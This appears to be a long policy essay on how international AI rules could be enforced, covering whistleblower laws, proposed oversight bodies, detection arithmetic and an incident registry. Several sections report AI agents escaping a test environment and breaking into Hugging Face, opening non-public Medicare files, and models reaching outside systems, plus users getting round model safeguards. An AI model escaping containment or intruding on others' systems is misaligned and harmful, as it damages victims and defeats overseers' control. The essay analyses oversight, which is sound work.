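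Two companies did change their conduct in the following months. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. It plans to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

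It is hard to credit the letter with any of this, because OpenAI had just disclosed new incidents in which its agents got into outside systems, and the Anthropic chief executive who announced the delay had himself signed the letter. Comparing companies by their number of signatories wouldn't isolate the letter's effect either. The selection problem applies here too, because employees are more likely to sign when their managers already agree with them. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly in September with a warning about existential risk, and Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The resignation may have influenced him, but he had supported the ability to slow down since at least July.

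Some work on the tools has begun. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training, and proposed using the measure to track the pace of progress. In early December three members of Congress released a draft SAFE AI Act, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe as the first bill to deal directly with pacing. It would let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

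The international part of the request has had less success. On 15 November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI supply chains and economic security. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists five proposed working groups, on subjects such as adoption and supply chains, but none is named for pacing.

Even if the US government granted the whole request, the letter would not show that employees can enforce an international rule. The signatories want governments to create something that doesn't exist yet, and we don't know whether they would hold their own employers to it.

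### Who may report, and to whom

California's SB 53, the European Union's rules and a bill before the US Congress all cover people who report dangers from AI, but they differ in whom they protect and which reports qualify.

| | California SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Pending |
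| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors, former staff and job applicants | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
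| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people in the company | The company, national authorities or the European AI Office; the public in some cases | Federal authorities, Congress or the company |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people SB 53 protects. It may therefore not protect an engineer on another team who comes across an alarming test result. She might still be able to use California's general law protecting people who report illegal acts. Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework, that general law can now cover some broken promises, including promises a company first made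 at Seoul.

In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an online channel where people can report breaches anonymously and still receive replies. An employee in San Francisco with an American contract could also send a report, but if she were fired for it, she would probably struggle to challenge the dismissal under European law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers even when no law is broken, the gap criticized in the 2024 letter. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the bill offers no financial reward and that Grassley tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending in November. Connecticut has adopted its own protections for AI whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United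 States*.

Even a good law against retaliation requires the employee to show why the company punished her. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone could prove retaliation in such a case, and that other employees will decide for themselves why she was dismissed.

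None of the international AI bodies described earlier appears to have a channel for reports from employees. The nearest substitutes are the national offices that hear complaints under the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies. Unions and NGOs can file complaints, but the offices mostly offer mediation and can't protect an employee from dismissal.

An employee who reported to an international body would take a considerable risk. SB 53 doesn't list any international body as an authorised recipient, and the federal law that protects people who disclose trade secrets to report a crime covers only confidential reports to American officials and lawyers. If she sent unpublished test results to the UN panel, her employer could sue her. For now, anyone who wants to report a breach of an international AI norm has to present it as a breach of domestic law and take it to a domestic authority.

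### Reasons employees may not act

Employees in the AI industry have shown their power most strongly in support of a chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and within days he was back and most of the board was gone. Many employees trusted Altman, but they were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Because skilled AI workers are scarce, their threats to resign could stop a dangerous project, but they can also defeat the people who are supposed to supervise it.

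Shares can also make it easier to resign, once employees can sell them. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, and somebody who has already sold can afford to leave. Coxon has even pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. But anyone who still holds shares loses money if a delay lowers their price.

Employees who object may also leave quietly. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and speaking up "voice", and pointed out that easy exit can weaken voice because the people who care most go first. If 20 of 100 employees object to a project and 15 of them resign, the objectors' share of the staff falls from 20 percent to about 6. Rob Wiblin is more hopeful, arguing in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies give way to pressure because many people in them want to do the right thing and because managers fear losing staff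 and recruits. He is campaigning for more such pressure, and his argument is more convincing for a well-publicised scandal than for a test result that only a few people have seen.

Automation threatens both kinds of leverage. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. A company that can quickly replace a researcher with software loses little if she resigns. Fewer people also need to know what the company is doing. If a project that once took 100 people takes ten, the chance of a report in the earlier example falls from 87 percent to 18 percent. Employees' main worry is fast, automated development, and they would have the least power over it.

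### A case that would count

There is very little direct evidence of employees enforcing an international rule on an AI developer. In one similar case, employees held OpenAI to a voluntary pledge with help from journalists and legislators, but the pledge was American. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI employees thought the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week, despite its promise to the White House to test new models thoroughly. Five senators wrote to OpenAI for an explanation. The company said it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The story appeared two months after the release, and OpenAI kept the model on sale.

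For a stronger case, suppose governments agree that no developer should use a new model to build its successor until outsiders have tested it. One developer plans to skip the test. Sixty of its engineers cite the agreement and refuse to work on the successor, and the company waits for the test at a cost of $100 million. Internal messages from before the refusal would show whether the company had meant to skip the test.

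Researchers would still have to find out what the agreement added, since Google's employees succeeded without one in 2018. The best comparison would be a similar dispute at the same company shortly before governments reached the agreement. If only ten engineers refused in the earlier dispute and the company went ahead, the agreement may have given those who refused only in the later one a reason to join, or at least some confidence that they wouldn't be alone.

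## Whether the conditions hold for a body overseeing frontier AI

Engineers have no international rule to invoke. Since September 2026, heads of government, scientists and AI companies have proposed ways to oversee frontier AI, but they disagree about whether an international body that can't punish anyone would be worth creating. Earlier cases suggest that such a body would work only if someone outside the company learns about a breach, the people the breach would harm have influence in the developer's home country, and the law gives them a way to act before the harm occurs.

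### Proposals for an international body

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider founding an institution that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and convene governments once AI systems pass agreed capability thresholds.

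None of those tasks involves a penalty. The argument for starting with them is that governments can agree on what counts as an incident, and where to report one, long before they agree on punishments. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call the same day (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to set up a framework with independent oversight by next year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He also wanted comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). NGOs and national agencies would need these to compare companies.

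But the call creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA is a limited precedent, because an AI agency would have to start with the countries that already have the technology, whereas the IAEA mostly inspects countries that have no nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers let inspectors into only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

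In an open letter on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards, the precautions that keep a model inside its test environment. The body would also maintain a registry, eventually public, of significant security incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays Reuters, says the letter rejected voluntary industry commitments as insufficient. The scientists also want developers to keep frontier models off outside networks at first, and to adopt strict containment now, while governments work out a formal regime.

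Outsiders can't see whether a laboratory has disconnected a computer from the internet. They heard about last summer's incidents because containment had failed. Stricter containment would reduce accidents, but it would also give outsiders fewer warnings. A containment rule therefore depends more on inspectors than on campaigners.

Researchers have worked out how inspectors might check some rules on AI. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the records matched the training run the developer had declared. If a hidden run occupied 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the inspectors would need a complete list of chips and permission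 to enter the buildings that house them. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six approaches to verification. Three use features of the chips or devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies.

Other critics would start with domestic law. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes him). He thinks the European Union and the United States could act today by enforcing European technology law and the laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. Henna Virkkunen, the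 EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. In the United States, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, has proposed a scheme that needs no international body. The government would license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models.

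Leicht goes further in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* and calls preventive international agreements on AI nearly impossible. He thinks the leading powers' interests stand in the way, and he doubts that better-designed agreements would change that. The United States builds most frontier models and could regulate them through its own state or federal institutions, so it needs little from other countries. Verification would require governments to show outsiders model weights or training details that they increasingly treat as strategic secrets. A smaller country that joined a Chinese-led effort could lose access to American chips and models.

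Leicht expects leaders to strike narrow deals in a hurry after a crisis, and he wants experts to have short, separable proposals ready for that moment. He wrote before the incidents of 2026 and thought a wake-up call was becoming less likely. The incidents caused more alarm than he seems to have expected, but they have not so far produced a binding agreement.

### Alternatives in Washington

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation based on independent audits and internal controls. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

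On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Some of these commitments are precise enough for a journalist to check, for example by asking each company on 1 January who its auditor is. Finding out what the auditor found may be much harder, since CNA's account mentions no duty to publish.

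Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are also planning a body of their own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with other companies on standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Nobody has set out what powers it would have.

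The companies took the idea from FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. Federal law requires most brokers to join, and a federal agency supervises FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. The planned authority would lack that supervision, and a developer could presumably leave. Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

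A minister could point to either scheme and say that nothing more is needed. The standards authority could also define "incident" before governments do, and companies might well leave out the cases that embarrass them most. But an auditor with access to a developer's records may find problems that no international body would see. The two approaches could work together if the accord's signatories let outsiders read the audits, or if an international body published a list of who had met each deadline.

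### Who found out about the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The UN's scientific panel called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data.

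No international rule applied to either incident, but both show how outsiders learn of such incidents. Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company established on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The Australian government learned of the Medicare access from OpenAI.

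| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | The victim | OpenAI |
| Who identified the cause | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What outsiders would have known if OpenAI had kept quiet | That somebody had broken in | Possibly nothing |

Dai's monitoring theory requires victims to notice the harm and know who caused it. Hugging Face noticed the harm but apparently needed OpenAI's help to identify the cause, even though it has far more technical expertise than most potential victims. A hospital or a water utility would probably do worse. In a third case, Anthropic reported that models under evaluation had got into other organisations' systems because a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic disclosed these breaches at the end of July, and Anadolu Agency dated the earliest to April.

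We can't tell from these cases how often outsiders detect a breach, because the list omits breaches that nobody noticed or disclosed. The cases also all involved somebody outside the company. A developer that skips a promised test or trains a model past an agreed threshold leaves no trace on an outsider's computer. The agents at Hugging Face set off an alarm because they went somewhere they shouldn't have, but a model that never leaves the laboratory won't set one off, so outsiders have to depend on employees, auditors or regulators. National AI institutes can test some models before release, but only if the developer and its government allow it.

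### Why detection limits everything else

Suppose a developer breaks an international rule, and an NGO campaign, a regulator and the company's own employees each have a 20 percent chance of making it stop. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.49

Three weak channels together would therefore stop about half of known breaches. But people can only object to breaches they have heard of, so the overall chance of stopping a breach is lower. It is 15 percent if 30 percent of breaches come to light (0.3 × 0.49), and 39 percent if 80 percent do.

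Detecting more breaches helps much more than adding channels. Going from three independent channels to six raises the chance of stopping a known breach from 49 to 74 percent, but if only 30 percent of breaches are detected, just 22 percent of all breaches are stopped. Keeping three channels and raising detection to 80 percent would stop 39 percent.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An NGO and a regulator may rely on the same leaked document, and both fail if it is wrong. Employees are bolder when a regulator might listen to them. A single government decision can close several channels at once, as when the White House's request in September cut British testers off from two companies' new models. Suppose the political climate is favourable a quarter of the time, and each channel succeeds 65 percent of the time when it is and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. Each channel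 still succeeds 20 percent of the time on average, but the three now tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case they always do.

| Share of breaches that come to light | Independent channels | Channels that share a political climate | Channels that always succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 35% | 20% |
| 80% | 39% | 28% | 16% |
| 30% | 15% | 10% | 6% |

All these numbers are invented, and the real ones surely vary from breach to breach. A flagrant breach, for example, is easier to detect and to campaign against. "Success" also has to come in time. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, so even a victim that went public within days could not have used publicity to stop it. Such pressure can change what a company does next, but it is much less useful against a single irreversible event.

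### The United States

In June 2026, after a report that users could get round the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The federal government can evidently take a frontier model off the market, even though its accord with the companies is voluntary in tone. People also asked what the evidence was and how anyone could review the decision.

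So the government has the power, but someone has to get the government to use it. Australians whose files an American agent opens can't vote in American elections, just as Swedish anglers couldn't vote in Britain against its power stations. Americans can vote, and they face many of the same risks. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. The survey doesn't show how many of them would choose a candidate for that reason.

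Opponents know what they want and have money. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include prominent technology investors, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. The industry is divided, though. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. At the UN Security Council in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards and fast incident reporting, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed ways for states to assess frontier models and verify what others were doing (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

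Executives who say this may be sincere, and may also prefer rules that their companies can meet more cheaply than their rivals can. The industry would not be united against an international rule. The rule's opponents still look stronger within the federal executive, since even a standards body that the companies had asked for could not get federal backing. Some state legislatures are more receptive, as the laws in California and New York show.

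An international body could also reach American companies directly. In November, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The US government didn't sign. Neither did Google or Meta, which could gain customers from a signatory that shut down a profitable model. BetaKit adds that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the promises.

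The countries that backed the September call have leverage because American developers want their business. They could, for instance, require suppliers in public contracts to report any intrusion by their agents within 72 hours. A country acting alone would have to fear losing access to American models, as Leicht describes, and the 18 days in June showed how suddenly that can happen. The threat would be harder to make against twenty countries at once, because the developers would lose twenty markets.

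### China

In China, citizens can't vote against the government for tolerating a dangerous model, and NGOs have little freedom to campaign about one. An employee who reported a Chinese developer to a foreign body would take a far greater risk than an American would. Foreign groups can test published Chinese models, but too late to stop their release.

China has a stronger domestic legal basis than the United States. Since August 2023, Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to register many of their services with the authorities and submit a security assessment. The rules mostly cover the content a model generates, but because the government already approves services before launch, it could also check for dangerous capabilities without creating new institutions. However, no one outside the state can make it do so.

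Influence on China would therefore have to come through officials and experts, or from the leaders themselves. Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI should always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A Chinese scientist who wants stricter testing can quote that statement to a ministry at much less risk than quoting a foreign report. Quoting an American report would have been especially risky that week, because the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November and Beijing had objected. Criticism from a body that China regards as American would probably have the effect Terman found for criticism between rivals.

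In September the US and Chinese governments agreed on their own channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Before the November summit, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an incident and who would staff the channel on each side. An incident might be a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. The summit brought promises of cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

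A hotline could prevent a war if one country's AI agents got into the other's power grid and each government had to decide whether the attack was deliberate. It would not help domestic enforcement, because campaigners, judges and voters would not see the messages unless somebody published them. A public registry could inform these groups, but the leading powers have so far shown interest mainly in confidential channels.

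### Whether there is time

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work three and a half years later, in July 1957, which is fast for diplomacy. Inspections that covered all the nuclear material in a country started only in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN panel estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle now doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for three and a half years, the length would grow between 64-fold and about 1,450-fold. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but a capability threshold set at the start of negotiations could be useless by the time the agreement was signed.

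Leicht adds that governments reopen whatever their negotiators have agreed each time they realise that AI matters more than they had thought. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a minor subject and almost failed once ministers took an interest, because they didn't trust compromises that specialists had reached with other priorities in mind.

Judging by the diplomatic calendar, a treaty with inspectors is very unlikely before some of the risks it is meant to address have arrived. The UN General Assembly has an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December, which Biometric Update describes as a way to build support for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. Britain, which didn't sign the September call, wants to use its coming G20 presidency to form what The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) calls a regulatory coalition of the willing.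 Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he will outline his ideas at the G20 summit in Florida later in December. A group of willing countries could begin in 2027 on some smaller measures that don't need a treaty.

### What to build

The arithmetic above suggests starting with detection. The scientists' letter, Bengio and Altman all call for some form of incident reporting, and a public incident registry would be the natural first project. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident, and each would have to require reports under its own law, since the body couldn't demand them. The main drawback is that publication can help attackers, so the registry would need to hold back technical details until the developer had fixed the problem. Like a scorecard, it could also make the companies that look hardest for incidents seem the most dangerous, unless it published how much testing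 each company did.

The registry could estimate what share of incidents gets reported by comparing two lists. Suppose that in one year victims and outside researchers report 20 incidents, developers report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers then reported 12 of the outsiders' 20 incidents, or 60 percent. If they also reported 60 percent of all incidents, the total would be 50. The two lists together contain 38 different incidents (20 + 30 − 12), or about 76 percent of that total. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate is too optimistic if some incidents are hard for everybody to notice, which is likely. Even so, if the figure rose from 40 to 70 percent over several years, with the same definition of an incident, that would be good evidence that detection had improved.

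The body should also publish findings about each company by name. Customers and regulators can't act on a finding that "some developers" skipped a test. But the companies would dispute the findings, and those that had given access voluntarily might withdraw it. Governments with a national champion would pressure the staff, as governments did over the Doing Business ranking. The body would be safer drawing on information that member states' regulators have collected under legal powers, though a regulator can also protect its own country's industry.

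The body could test whether naming companies makes a difference by warning them 60 days before it publishes and keeping a random selection of findings private, as in the earlier example of the 40 weaknesses. A rush of repairs in the last two weeks before publication, only among the findings due to be published, would suggest that the prospect of being named had caused it.

Breaches inside a laboratory will rarely be discovered unless employees are legally protected when they report them. Member states would need to name the body in their whistleblower laws as an authorised recipient of these reports. An American developer would worry that a report to an office with Chinese staff could pass confidential information to the Chinese government, and a Chinese developer would have the same worry about the American government. National offices could instead receive the reports and pass on only what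 they had confirmed, but then a government could suppress a report that embarrassed it.

A compromise would be to tell the international body that a report exists and when the national office closed it, but not what it says. The number of reports would not prove whether the system worked. The best sign that it did would be confirmed breaches that neither the company nor any victim had disclosed, reported by people who still had their jobs a year later.

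Drafting a model legal text would follow Leicht's advice to have something ready before the next crisis. The text could define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, require an outside audit and specify who may sue. Legislators could copy one clause without taking the rest. Its wording would have to be much more exact than that of the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented to technology executives on 4 December. Under those principles, "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but courts could interpret "proportionate" in very different ways.

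Exact wording becomes outdated, however, and a number is hard to change once twenty parliaments have copied it. The text could leave technical thresholds to an annex that the body revises every year, but under some constitutions a legislature can't delegate that decision. Countries might also copy a weak clause and do nothing more. The text would have proved useful if a legislature added a duty missing from its own earlier drafts and from industry practice, and a regulator or court then used it against a developer.

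Finally, NGOs need a regular way to take part. The body could let them submit evidence, read the reports that companies and governments file, and ask questions at public sessions. Developers may set up groups to support their own positions, so the body would have to make every participant disclose its funding. Organisations from rich countries would also tend to dominate unless somebody paid for others to take part. The most serious drawback is that China or the United States might refuse to join a body that let foreign NGOs question it. The founders may therefore have to choose between getting both powers to join and giving the public useful information.

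They could postpone that choice by opening the registry to NGOs from the start and keeping confidential talks between governments separate. After two years, they could check how many NGO submissions contained factual claims missing from the company's or government's own report, how many of those claims were true, and whether anything changed as a result. If NGOs mostly repeated what the companies had already published, their access would have done little beyond improving appearances.
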